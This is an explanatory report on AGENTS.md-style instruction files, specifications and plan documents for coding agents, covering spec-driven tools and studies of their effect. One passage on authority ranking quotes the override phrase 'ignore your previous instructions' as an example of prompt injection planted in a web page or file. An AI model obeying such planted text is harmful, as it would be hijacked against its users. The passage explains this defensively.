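# Written specifications and instruction files as carriers of goals for coding agents

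## What are these files, and why do coding agents need them?

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading and editing files and executing commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. A person gives the agent a task, such as fixing a bug or adding a page to a website. The model reads a file, makes an edit, runs the tests, and uses the failures to decide on its next edit. This can go on for hours with nobody watching. People who work with such agents increasingly write down what they want in text files kept with the code.

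Programmers call the software around the model the harness. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness, which supplies file access, the ability to run commands and the loop. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents the same way. Neither the model nor the harness comes with knowledge of the user's project.

### What the model does not know

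A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The training data includes a lot of public code, so a model may know a popular library well. It does not normally include a company's private repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its change history), and it cannot include a decision the user made this morning. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, so correcting the agent does not change them.

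A model's knowledge of even public software goes out of date. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found 44 projects in which Next.js, a framework for building websites, had inserted a warning to the model that the framework's interfaces may differ from those in its training data.

Everything about the project has to reach the model as text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The agent can fetch much of this text by opening source files and tests. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) lists things the agent cannot reliably work out from those files. A folder may hold code that another program generates, which nobody should edit by hand. Kubo, an open-source project in the Go language, must be built with `make build`, but an experienced Go programmer would reasonably type `go build`, which leaves out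 settings the project requires. Human contributors learn such things when colleagues review their work, as Zarzycki points out, while an agent often starts a task without that history.

Purposes are even harder to recover from code than commands. A program that logs people out after an hour contains the number 60, and the number looks the same whether someone chose it carefully or typed it as a placeholder.

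### Why telling the agent in chat is not enough

The user could explain all this in the chat, but the explanation would last for only one session, which is one continuous run of an agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, every Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, so it doesn't include what the user typed in earlier sessions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that its models in general can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction, and that they rarely know the user's full situation or intent.

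A coding agent can also lose track of a goal during a session. File contents and command output fill the context window, and near the limit Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, a step Anthropic calls compaction. The instruction file in the project's top folder survives because Claude Code rereads it from disk, but the summary may omit an instruction that the user gave only in conversation.

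There are partial ways around this. The harness keeps a transcript, so a user can resume an old conversation. Claude Code also has "auto memory", notes that the model writes for itself about the user's corrections and preferences, and about decisions it could not derive from the code. The harness loads an index of these notes at the start of each session. But the model chooses what to save, and the notes stay on one machine, so a colleague's agent never receives them. The notes are also files, written by the model instead of a person, so the goal still has to be written down somewhere to last.

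### Instruction files, specifications and plan documents

An instruction file is a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that an agent reads at the start of every session in a repository. It holds whatever applies to all work there, and it lasts as long as the project does. Two lines from the sample on the format's own website, AGENTS.md, give the flavour (`pnpm` is a tool that manages and runs JavaScript projects):

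```
- Run tests: `pnpm test`
- Single quotes, no semicolons
```

The format is ordinary Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists, and it has no required fields. Among the popular projects in Zarzycki's census, the median set of instructions was 818 words long, and about half of the statements in a typical set were rules. The most common specific subject was checking the work before declaring it done. About 74% of the directives came without a reason. This is a gap if the file is supposed to carry goals, because a rule without a reason gives the agent little help in a case its writer did not foresee.

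A specification, or spec, is a structured document stating what a piece of software must do, written to guide an agent's work on it. An invented sample, for a website that should sign out idle visitors:

```
A login session expires after 30 minutes without activity.
After expiry, the visitor's next click opens the login page.
```

*Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) separates specs from general context files by their scope. The general files are relevant to every agent session in the codebase, while a spec is relevant only to tasks that create or change the feature it describes. Some teams discard a spec once the feature works, and others keep it and edit it as the feature changes.

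A plan document lists the steps of a task, and often its progress and decisions, for one piece of work:

```
- [x] Store the time of each visitor's last request
- [ ] End the login session after 30 idle minutes
```

The ticked boxes make this file useful across sessions, because a new session can pick up at the line where the last one stopped. Once the work is finished, the plan is only of historical interest. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, which introduces a toolkit for producing such documents, puts the "what" and "why" of a feature in the specification and the technical choices in a plan, then breaks both into a separate list of small tasks. This report uses "plan document" to mean either the plan or the task list.

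People do not keep to these boundaries very strictly. Böckeler has heard "spec" used for any detailed prompt, and a team could put the 30-minute rule in AGENTS.md. The rule would then take up context in every session, even when the task is only to change a button's colour. If the rule were only in the plan, an agent would have little reason to look for it after the plan was done.

### How AGENTS.md became the common format

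In early 2025 each coding tool looked for its own file, so a project whose contributors used several tools needed several copies of the same advice. Socket's *AGENTS.md Gains Traction as an Open Format for AI Coding Agents* dates the first proposals for a shared file to May of that year. OpenAI released the format in August. Accounts of its origin differ slightly. OpenAI (2025) describes it as an internal solution for Codex, which needed a predictable place to find build steps and conventions, while the format's website credits a joint effort by Codex, Amp, Google's Jules, Cursor and Factory. Griffiths (2026), in *Measuring AGENTS.md*, says it began as OpenAI's solution for Codex and that the makers of other tools then adopted it voluntarily.

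On 9 December 2025 OpenAI gave AGENTS.md to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the Linux kernel. The other two founding projects were Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Block's agent framework goose (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic therefore helped found the body that took over AGENTS.md while its own agent, Claude Code, still looked for CLAUDE.md. Zarzycki dates Claude Code's support for AGENTS.md to 18 September 2026, and by default it reads that file only if the project has no CLAUDE.md. Many projects had already worked around this. Of the 2,388 projects in the census with both files, 1,540 had a CLAUDE.md that just pointed to AGENTS.md.

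The latest count of AGENTS.md files in public GitHub repositories is 1.4 million, from a search on 27 November 2026 reported in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026). In August 2025 there were about 20,000. Large projects often keep one file per subfolder, so there are fewer repositories than files. An AGENTS.md is in the top folder of 719,000 repositories, and a CLAUDE.md is in the top folder of slightly more. The AGENTS.md website still advertises "over 60k" projects, a figure that comes from the same kind of search but has not been updated since January.

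Zarzycki's census is a better guide to established software than counts across all of GitHub, which include many small personal projects. It covers 22,854 popular repositories with recent activity. In October 2026, 26.3% of them had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md, as did 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark). Sharma reports that the Linux kernel's repository gained an AGENTS.md this autumn, but that OpenAI deleted the one in the top folder of Codex's own repository at the end of September.

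### How a file reaches the model

When a session starts, the harness first sends the model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the harness's maker. Claude Code then inserts the instruction file into a user message, ahead of the user's request. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reproduces the text that Claude Code puts before the file, including the statement that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex also puts AGENTS.md in a user message, in a wrapper that labels it as instructions, but without the emphatic wording. Source files take a different route. The agent has to open them with a tool, and the model then receives their text as that tool's output.

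Developers train models to rank these routes differently. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, sets out a "chain of command" that gives each instruction an authority level, and the instruction with the higher level prevails in a conflict. Xu and Wu note that tool output has no authority of its own in this ranking. This is a security measure, because anyone could hijack a model that obeyed whatever text its tools returned, for example by putting "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file.

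In ordinary programming, a side effect of this ranking is that it can favor outdated instructions over current code. Xu and Wu give the example of "Use print() for progress messages", which is phrased as a command but records how the code looked when the line was written. If the team later switches to another method, the line still ranks as an instruction, while the newer code that contradicts it ranks as information. In their experiment with outdated files, the agents mostly followed the file.

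The order of precedence among the files is less settled. Under the convention on the AGENTS.md website, the file closest to the edited code overrides the others, and the user's chat prompts override every file. Claude Code, however, joins all the CLAUDE.md files it finds into one text, and Anthropic warns that the model may pick one arbitrarily if two instructions contradict each other.

Giving these files a high rank does not guarantee that the agent will follow them, either. Sharma stresses that nothing in the agent checks whether it followed the rules. Anthropic's documentation describes the files as context rather than enforced configuration. It directs users who need certainty to hooks, commands that the harness runs at fixed points regardless of what the model does.

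Specifications and plan documents usually aren't even loaded automatically. The agent opens them like any other file, so by Xu and Wu's reasoning their text should have the same low rank as the code. A specification then gets its force from an instruction to build from it, in either the user's message or the instruction file. Without that instruction, the agent may never open the document.

### Three ways to lose a 30-minute limit

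Suppose the website's owner wants visitors signed out after 30 idle minutes, but some months later a visitor stays signed in for much longer. This could have at least three explanations.

In one case, the document never included the limit. The owner asked for "secure login", and the agent needed a number for the code, so it chose 24 hours. This is underspecification, where the document or request leaves open a choice that the user cares about. GitHub argues in an article on its toolkit that a request as short as "add photo sharing to my app" leaves a model to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements. Adding the number solves only part of the problem. "Sessions expire after 30 minutes" does not specify whether the clock restarts with each click, and an agent that takes it to mean 30 minutes from login will sign people out while they are filling in a form.

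In another case, the document stated the limit, but the agent set it to 60 minutes anyway, perhaps because it copied a setting from elsewhere in the project. This is called implementation drift, where the agent departs from the document while carrying it out.

Or the agent correctly built the 30-minute limit, but the owner had it raised to 60 after visitors complained, and nobody updated the document. This is spec decay, in which a document becomes false because nobody updates it when the code or the intention changes.

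| | Owner now wants | Document | Code | What needs correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | 30 minutes | no limit given | 24 hours | document and code |
| Implementation drift | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | code |
| Spec decay | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | document |

An agent that opens this repository in a new session has only the information in the two middle columns, where drift and decay look identical but need opposite repairs. If the agent assumes the document is correct, it repairs drift, but in a case of decay it undoes a change the owner asked for. The change history may show which case it is if whoever raised the limit left a note explaining why. Otherwise, somebody has to ask the owner.

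Comparing the document with the code does not reveal underspecification. If the document sets no time limit, code that allows 24 hours, or a year, is consistent with it, even if the owner had 30 minutes in mind.

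## What happens, step by step, in spec-driven development?

Spec-driven development means writing a specification first and having an agent implement it. Several tools organize this work, mostly in the same order as GitHub's open-source Spec Kit, which goes from specification to plan to task list to code. Spec Kit works with more than 30 coding agents. The website's owner could use it to build the 30-minute limit as follows.

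### The idle timeout in Spec Kit

The owner first runs `specify init` in the project's folder. This adds templates, helper scripts and stored prompts, which make up the whole toolkit, according to Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025). When the owner later types `/speckit.specify`, the agent receives one of the stored prompts, with instructions for filling in a template. The same model does the writing at every step, and the owner could get much the same result by typing the instructions themselves.

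The setup doesn't change the existing code. GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* suggests starting with one change that a person can review on its own, and advises against documenting the whole system first. The excerpts below are invented, but their headings and labels follow Spec Kit's templates.

The owner writes a constitution once per project. It holds principles that apply to every later change:

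```
I. Reversible migrations
Every database migration MUST include a rollback plan.

II. Tested login
Every change to login MUST come with an automated test.
```

A migration is a change to the structure of the database, and a rollback plan explains how to undo it. The migration rule comes from GitHub's sample. The constitution covers the same topics as an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, but Spec Kit also has the agent check its later plans against the constitution. GitHub tells teams to include only rules they already follow or have agreed to adopt, because unrealistic rules add noise to those checks.

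Next the owner describes the feature:

```
/speckit.specify Sign visitors out after 30 minutes without activity,
because many of them use shared computers. Do not change how they log in.
```

The owner doesn't mention any technology yet, as GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* advises. From these two sentences the agent drafts a much longer file, `spec.md`, which might include:

```
User Story 1 - Sign out idle visitors (Priority: P1)

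The specification includes acceptance scenarios, which describe how the software should behave in particular situations. For example, if a signed-in visitor clicks a link after being idle for 31 minutes, the login page opens. If they have been idle for only 29 minutes, the link works and the 30 minutes start again.

Edge Cases
- What happens when the limit passes while a visitor fills in a form?

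Functional Requirements
- FR-001: System MUST end a login session after 30 minutes
  without activity.
- FR-002: System MUST count as activity
  [NEEDS CLARIFICATION: clicks only, or typing too?]
```

The scenarios are acceptance criteria, the conditions that the finished software must meet to count as done. Each one gives a starting state, an action and an expected result, so it is easy to turn into a test. Later files can refer to a single requirement by its number. The marker in FR-002, which appears in the copy of the template that Co-op Cloud hosts, lets the agent record a question instead of guessing. The marker helps only if the agent notices there is a choice to make.

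With `/speckit.clarify`, the agent asks the owner its open questions and writes the answers into the spec. If the owner answers that typing counts, FR-002 becomes "System MUST count clicks and typing as activity." The `/speckit.checklist` command has the agent check the requirements for gaps, vague wording and contradictions. GitHub's *Spec Kit*, the toolkit's README, compares the resulting checklists to "unit tests for English". One item might be whether the spec defines "activity". Both commands are optional, but GitHub recommends them for production features and anything with meaningful ambiguity.

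Only now does the owner bring in technology. After `/speckit.plan` and a sentence or two about the tools the project uses, the agent writes `plan.md`:

```
Technical Context
Python web application, PostgreSQL database, existing test suite

The change passes both items in the Constitution Check. Its migration is reversible because a rollback script removes the new column, and its login tests cover both sides of the 30-minute limit.

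Design
- Store the time of the last activity in a new column, last_seen.
- While a visitor types in a form, the page sends the server
  a short request once a minute.
```

The last line is there because of the owner's answer about typing. Clicking a link sends a request to the server, but on an ordinary page, typed text stays in the browser until the visitor submits the form. Unless the page sent extra requests, the server could not distinguish a visitor who is writing from one who has left.

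The command `/speckit.tasks` then has the agent break the spec and the plan into steps, in `tasks.md`:

```
- [ ] T001 Add last_seen to the sessions table in db/014_last_seen.sql
- [ ] T002 [P] [US1] Test idle times of 29 and 31 minutes
      in tests/test_idle.py
- [ ] T003 [US1] End idle login sessions in app/sessions.py
- [ ] T004 [P] [US1] Send a request once a minute during typing
      in static/form.js
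```

`[US1]` ties a task to User Story 1, and `[P]` marks tasks the agent can do in parallel. GitHub wants each task to be small enough to implement and test on its own, so the agent can check its work as it goes and the developer can review one focused change at a time.

Before any coding, `/speckit.analyze` has the agent compare the spec, the plan and the task list. It should find a problem here, because the plan calls for a rollback script and no task creates one. GitHub puts the check at this stage because the plan and the tasks are still easy to change.

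When the owner runs `/speckit.implement`, the agent works through the task list and writes the code. The owner then runs a newer command, `/speckit.converge`, and the agent compares the code with the three documents and adds any missing work to `tasks.md` as new tasks. The owner repeats the two commands until the tool reports "Converged".

If the agent had set the limit to 60 minutes, this last step should catch it. But if the owner had typed 30 and needed 10, every step would pass, because only the owner can compare the spec with what they want. In its launch post for the toolkit, GitHub leaves that comparison to the user, who is supposed to verify each document before moving on to the next. A language model also does the checks by reading text, so there is no guarantee that the agent will respect them, as Böckeler points out about the checklists.

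### What happens to the specification afterwards

Some months later, the owner wants 60 minutes instead of 30. Böckeler distinguishes three levels of spec use, and the team's level determines what happens to `spec.md`.

At the level Böckeler calls spec-first, the team writes a spec before the code and uses it for the task at hand. Nobody maintains it afterwards, so the team writes a new spec to change 30 minutes to 60. A spec-anchored team keeps the original spec and edits it whenever the feature changes, so somebody replaces 30 with 60 in both the spec and the code. In spec-as-source, people edit only the spec, so the owner changes the number there and a tool regenerates the code. Each level includes the one before it. Every approach she found in 2025 was at least spec-first, but the tools often left it unclear what should happen to the spec later.

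Spec Kit was one of the tools that were vague about how long a spec should last. GitHub's launch post called specs "living, executable artifacts that evolve with the project", which sounds spec-anchored. But the toolkit created a new Git branch, a separate line of work, for every spec. Teams normally merge a branch into the main code when a change is done, so Böckeler concluded that a spec was meant to last only as long as the change.

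GitHub has since made the branches optional, and its guide for existing projects now lists three options for teams to choose from. They can leave each feature's folder unchanged as a historical record. They can keep `spec.md` up to date and regenerate the plan and tasks from it. Or they can update the spec with what they discover in the code or the plan, and then bring all the files into line. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub documented this choice only in June 2026. Spec Kit's developers use the toolkit on Spec Kit itself, but they have Git ignore the resulting `specs/` folder, so those specs never enter the project's history.

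### How Kiro, OpenSpec and Tessl differ

Kiro, from Amazon Web Services, is a code editor and command-line tool with its own agent, whereas Spec Kit adds files to a project for whatever agent the user already has. For each feature, Kiro writes `requirements.md`, `design.md` and `tasks.md`, which correspond roughly to Spec Kit's specification, plan and task list. Kiro's nearest equivalent to the constitution is a set of "steering" files about the product, technology and code layout.

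The requirements follow a sentence pattern called EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), which ties each behavior to a trigger:

```
WHEN a visitor has been idle for 30 minutes
THE SYSTEM SHALL end the login session.
```

According to Kiro's documentation, the user should look for missing scenarios and confirm the requirements when they are right. Approval is a formal step between phases in Kiro, while in Spec Kit the user just runs the next command, and OpenSpec doesn't require approval. Each task in Kiro lists the numbers of the requirements it serves, so a reader can trace it back to its purpose.

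When Böckeler tried Kiro in 2025, she found no mention of reusing the requirements document for later tasks. By October 2026, according to Agarwal and colleagues, Kiro's documentation prescribed a living spec, which the user updates as the feature's requirements change. To raise the limit, the owner would edit the existing `requirements.md`.

OpenSpec, by a company called Fission AI, separates what the software does now from what somebody wants to change. It keeps one spec for each "capability", its word for a feature or other part of the system. The agent does not edit that spec directly when a change begins. It writes the change in a folder of its own, where it can also put a proposal, a design and a task list:

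```
openspec/
  specs/login/spec.md                     current behavior of login
  changes/idle-timeout/
    proposal.md   design.md   tasks.md
    specs/login/spec.md                   requirements to add
```

When the work is complete, OpenSpec merges the new requirements into the capability spec and moves the change folder to an archive. After the later increase, `specs/login/spec.md` would give the limit as 60 minutes, and the archive would hold two change records, one for 30 and one for 60. A new agent can read the current rule in one place, and a person can look up when it changed. The archive may not explain why it changed, because most of the archived records Agarwal and colleagues found were written by agents and described the change without giving the reasons for it.

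Tessl went furthest towards spec-as-source. When Böckeler tried its framework in autumn 2025, it was in private beta and matched each spec to one code file. The spec listed the functions that other parts of the program could call, with tags such as `@generate` and `@test` to mark what the tool should produce. Running `tessl build` generated the code file, which could carry a comment at the top warning people not to edit it. Running `tessl document` did the reverse, writing a spec from existing code. Unlike with a compiler, Böckeler got different code from the same spec on different runs, and had to make the spec more and more specific to get repeatable results.

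| | What one spec covers | How the owner raises 30 minutes to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Spec Kit | one change | writes a new spec or edits the old one, as the team has agreed |
| Kiro | one feature | edits the feature's requirements |
| OpenSpec | one capability, plus a separate spec for each change | has the agent write a change spec, which the tool merges and archives |
| Tessl (2025 beta) | one code file | edits the spec and regenerates the code |

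### How Agarwal and colleagues studied actual use

The steps described so far are mostly what the tools' makers prescribe. Agarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, compared this with what people do. Between May and September 2026 they interviewed 21 practitioners, of whom eight had built and released a spec-driven tool and 13 were users. Because the makers' accounts largely matched the published documentation, the researchers treated them as the prescribed view and looked for places where the users did something else. They also analyzed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments.

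Interviews and posts only show what people say they do, so the researchers also collected 470,795 spec files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Much of this collection is of little use for studying working teams. A single app generator, caffeine.ai, accounts for 13,749 of the repositories, and others hold homework or copied templates. So the researchers analyzed only repositories that used a named tool and had at least ten stars, an open-source license, and at least ten commits (saved sets of changes) to their specs. This left 266 repositories with 36,890 specs, including 13 Kiro repositories that required a separate search because Kiro names its files differently.

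Of the 1,031 repositories that remained before the last filter, only about a quarter had the ten commits to their specs that it required. Among the Kiro repositories, 13 out of 171 did. Some of the rest may have been new or needed few changes, but many projects seem to try a tool once and go no further.

The researchers had a language model read 1,000 of the specs and label their contents. The model had to quote a passage to support each label. The results describe public projects and mostly one tool, OpenSpec, which produced 78.4% of the files in the sample. The interviewees volunteered, so they are probably keener on the method than developers in general.

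### Specifications contain more of the "how" than the tools prescribe

Spec Kit and OpenSpec tell users to keep implementation detail out of the specification. For example, "System MUST end a login session after 30 minutes without activity" belongs in `spec.md`, while "Store the time in `last_seen`" belongs in the plan. In practice, a spec would quite likely contain both. Agarwal and colleagues found requirements in nearly all the specs they judged, but 77.6% also contained implementation detail, and in 58.2% it took up a section or more. Three quarters of the specs with such detail named particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions.

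The interviews show a similar split. Six of the eight tool makers kept implementation detail out of their specs, while 11 of the 13 users included it, though four of those 11 did so only for some tasks.

The researchers offer three explanations, and more than one could be true. People may add the detail because the agent needs it. One participant's team specified the "how" wherever it believed the AI was weak. Another supplied error codes and descriptions of internal interfaces, which the agent could not have inferred. The researchers suggest that detail that makes up for a weak model may become unnecessary as models improve, but a better model will still need access to a company's private error codes.

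It may also be unrealistic to settle the "what" before the "how". Requirements and design tend to develop together, and participants said that what they wanted kept developing as they built. The idle timeout is a small example. Whether typing counts as activity looks like a question purely about behavior, but the owner might never think to ask it without knowing that the server cannot detect typing. Even someone who wants to keep the "what" and the "how" separate may find it hard. Böckeler was often unsure while using Spec Kit whether a detail was functional or technical.

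The remaining explanation is that the tool determines where the detail goes. The headings in committed specs mostly match the tool's template. Implementation detail filled a section or more in 88% of Spec Kit's specs, but in only 40% of OpenSpec's archived change specs. OpenSpec gives the agent a separate design file, which may explain part of its lower figure. But Spec Kit has a separate plan file and the same advice to leave the detail out, so a separate file is evidently not enough. The researchers judged each spec on its own text and did not check whether neighboring files repeated the detail.

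Agents drafted the specs for nearly all the participants, so some of this detail may be there because the model wrote it and nobody took it out, rather than because anyone decided it was necessary. The study cannot distinguish between these causes. It proposes experiments that vary the amount of detail while keeping the task, the model and the acceptance criteria the same.

### People change the workflow, or skip it

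Only two of the 21 participants used a tool with its default settings. Eight extended an existing tool, for example with their company's conventions, and eleven had built their own tool or workflow, including all eight makers. Building one's own tool was also the most frequent theme in the Reddit material. One maker said of an existing tool, "I tried it and I hated it". Users can customize GitHub's Spec Kit with replacement templates, and its README links to a demonstration that changes the whole workflow into pirate speak.

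Participants also disagreed about how much a single spec should cover. Thirteen wrote one for each change, as Spec Kit and OpenSpec do by default. Seven, four of them tool makers, organized their specs around parts of the system instead. A spec for each change is easy to give an agent as a task. But without something like OpenSpec's merge step, a reader who wants to know the current time limit may have to find every spec that changed it and work out which came last.

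The checkpoints vary as well. Seven participants approved each phase of every change, more or less as GitHub describes, though some only skimmed the documents. Ten approved the spec and then let agents implement it with little supervision, relying on tests and other agents to review the work. Three designed the whole system before any code existed, sometimes over months.

Most people did not use spec-driven development for everything. They commonly skipped it for small tasks, bug fixes and one-off scripts, and prompted the agent directly. When software in use needs an urgent repair, one participant said, "there is no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow". The specs in the repositories fit this account, since about 82% described new features, 16.5% bug fixes and 24.3% restructuring of existing code (a spec could count in more than one group). These percentages cover only existing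 specs, so they do not measure how many features people built without one.

The toolmakers do not always insist on the full process either. Spec Kit now includes an optional, shorter workflow for bugs, in which the agent assesses the cause, fixes it and tests the fix. GitHub also says that small fixes to Spec Kit itself can go through the usual issue, review and test steps without a spec.

Participants differed on which changes count as small. Six users and two makers judged by the size or complexity of the task, while three users and four makers judged by risk or uncertainty. No participant described a rule that a whole team followed. The idle timeout takes only a few lines of code, so by size it hardly needs a spec, but by risk it does, because a mistake could leave people's accounts open on shared computers. Raising the limit to 60 minutes later changes a single number, so many of the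 users would just tell the agent to do it and leave the spec out of date.

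## Do repository instruction files make agents work better?

When people skip the specification for a small change, the agent still gets the project's instruction file. Researchers have measured how these files affect agents' work, and their results seem contradictory at first.

### What developers write in them

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and the GitHub Copilot equivalent) from 1,925 public repositories. The median length was between about 340 and 540 words, depending on the tool. In the 332 files they labeled by hand, testing was the most common subject (75.9%), followed by coding details such as style (70.8%) and system architecture (68.1%). Only 14.8% covered security and 14.5% performance.

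Most of this is about how to work on the software. In the Compass file, for example, the command `yarn test:core` comes with a note that it takes about two seconds and that the agent should never cancel it. A file can also describe what the software should be like for its users. The contributor.info file specifies an "invisible, Netflix-like user experience", in which nobody has to click "Load Data". But only 8.7% of the files included anything about the user interface or user experience.

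Developers changed between 59% and 67% of these files after the first version, depending on the tool. They add much more than they delete, so old lines can remain after the code has changed.

### Do agents complete more tasks?

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the largest of the three main experiments. They needed real tasks from projects whose developers had already written an instruction file, which ruled out SWE-bench, the standard collection of tasks from GitHub issues. Its popular Python projects had no such files. So the researchers built their own collection, CtxBench, with 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python repositories. They based each task on a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, that the project had accepted. (News reports from March 2026, such as InfoQ (2026), describe an earlier version of the study, in which the collection was called AGENTbench.)

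The study tested four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a smaller open model. Each agent attempted every CtxBench task without an instruction file, with a file that a model generated from the repository, and with the developers' file. The agents also attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, with and without generated files. An attempt succeeded if the code passed all the tests, which were hidden from the agent.

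The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, from about 60% to 62%. This increase is not statistically significant (p = 0.21), since chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on CtxBench, but neither drop was significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, by about 4 points. The paper's introduction gives this gap as 7%, which fits the relative difference between the two success rates.

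Results varied by agent. Claude Code did slightly worse with the developers' files (70.3%) than with none (73.2%), while Qwen Code, the weakest agent, improved from 45.7% without the files to 53.6% with them. Each of these rates has a standard error of around 4 points, so neither difference is strong evidence of an effect.

One reason the files didn't help more seems to be that the agents could find most of the information elsewhere. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the repositories, generated files improved success by 2.7 points and outperformed the developers' files. This test excluded Claude Code because of its cost. Many of the files contained overviews of the codebase, but these did not help the agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

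Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested newer models and examined whether it matters how the agent receives the information. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 worked on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, all drawn from three Python repositories. The agents got either no file, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, or a set of wiki pages to open when needed. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each condition, which gave 288 usable runs.

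Claude Code passed the hidden tests in 53.3% of runs without a file and in 55.6% with either an instruction file or the wiki. Codex's pass rate fell from 58.8% without a file to 56.9% with AGENTS.md and 52.9% with the wiki. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Khatri calculates that it would have detected even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. Most of the tasks were also too easy or too hard to show a difference, because the agent passed or failed them regardless of how it got the information.

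Khatri also looked at runs that failed only a few tests, and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the repository. This isn't entirely convincing, because a single sentence in the task description might have prevented one of the failures. The program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. A general instruction file would be unlikely to contain that sentence, though, so the case still fits the finding that such files rarely turn a failing task into a passing one.

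### Do they work faster or more cheaply?

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, measured time and token use instead and got a more favorable result. They ran Codex on 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time per task was 28.64% lower (70 seconds instead of 99), and the median number of output tokens, the pieces of text that the model writes, was 16.58% lower. The researchers did not test whether the code was correct. They only compared a sample of 50 results with the human-written changes to make sure that the agent had made a serious attempt.

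In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, by contrast, generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CtxBench, and the developers' own files raised it by up to 19%. With a file, the agents ran more tests, searched more and read more of the code.

Part of the conflict may come from what each team counted. Output tokens are only a small part of what a model processes, and in Lulla and colleagues' data, the median total of input and output tokens was slightly higher with the file. Gloaguen and colleagues' cost figures cover both input and output. The tasks also differed. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines, and only files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. They suspect that such files save the agent some exploring, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents took more steps with instruction files.

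Khatri suggests that the two studies disagree because one used Codex and the other used Claude. That can't be the whole explanation, since two of the four agents Gloaguen and colleagues tested ran on Codex, and their costs went up too.

The file's contents probably matter more. The AGENTS.md of opshin, one of Khatri's three repositories, includes a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Without the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt. With it, the average fell to 2.44, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. This is weak evidence, because Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards, in a handful of tasks, and Codex was no faster with the file. But it shows how a file could save time. Other files would slow an agent down. In the collection by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, for example, a developer added "Run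 tests before committing" to one file, presumably intending the agent to spend the extra time on testing.

| | Agents | Tasks | Success with a file | Time and cost with a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Claude Code, Codex (two models), Qwen Code | 138 from CtxBench, 300 from SWE-bench Lite | +2.4 points (developers' files), −0.5 and −2 points (generated files), none significant | cost up by as much as 19% (developers' files), 20% and 23% (generated files) |
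| Lulla and colleagues | Codex | 124 small pull requests | not tested | median time down 28.64% |
| Khatri | Claude Code, Codex | 17 (15 for Claude Code) | no measurable difference | mostly unchanged, fewer full test runs in one repository |

Only two of the three experiments measured correctness, and neither found a clear effect, so the three don't contradict each other on it. A benefit of a few points is still possible. Both of those experiments used only Python, which models know well from training, so files might help more with less common languages or unusual tools. There are also newer versions of the tested models, which may need less help or make better use of it.

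### What the tests could not measure

The experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues is good evidence on whether instruction files supply knowledge that an agent needs to get a task right. It is much weaker evidence on whether the files convey what a user wants, mostly because of choices that made the benchmark fair.

Many of the original requests were too vague to test, and some pull requests had no description. The researchers therefore had a language model write a full description of each task from the original discussion and the accepted solution. For a new feature, the model had to specify the inputs, outputs and error handling, including the exact wording of any messages. The researchers also set up each project's software environment before the agent started. As a result, the instruction file had less missing information to supply than it would in ordinary work, where a user might type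 one sentence and the agent might have to work out how to build the project.

Rewriting the SWE-bench task descriptions in the same way raised GPT-5.2's success rate without an instruction file from 57.0% to 70.8%, and the Qwen model's from 30.3% to 46.9%. Some of this gain might come from hints, since the model that wrote the descriptions had access to the solution, although it was instructed not to reveal it. Even so, the gain is several times larger than the average effect of any instruction file in the study. Agents evidently benefit from more information about what the user wants, at least when it concerns the task at hand.

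The hidden tests have a similar limitation. A fair test has to accept every reasonable solution, so the researchers checked the tests by hand and loosened the 25 of 138 sets that were too strict. In one case, they removed a requirement that an error message use particular wording. This is the right approach for testing whether code works. But a project's conventions are largely choices between solutions that all work, such as single or double quotes, or one library instead of another, and a test that accepts every working solution cannot reward the agent for picking the one the developers prefer. It also could not easily check a subjective goal, such as making contributor.info feel like Netflix.

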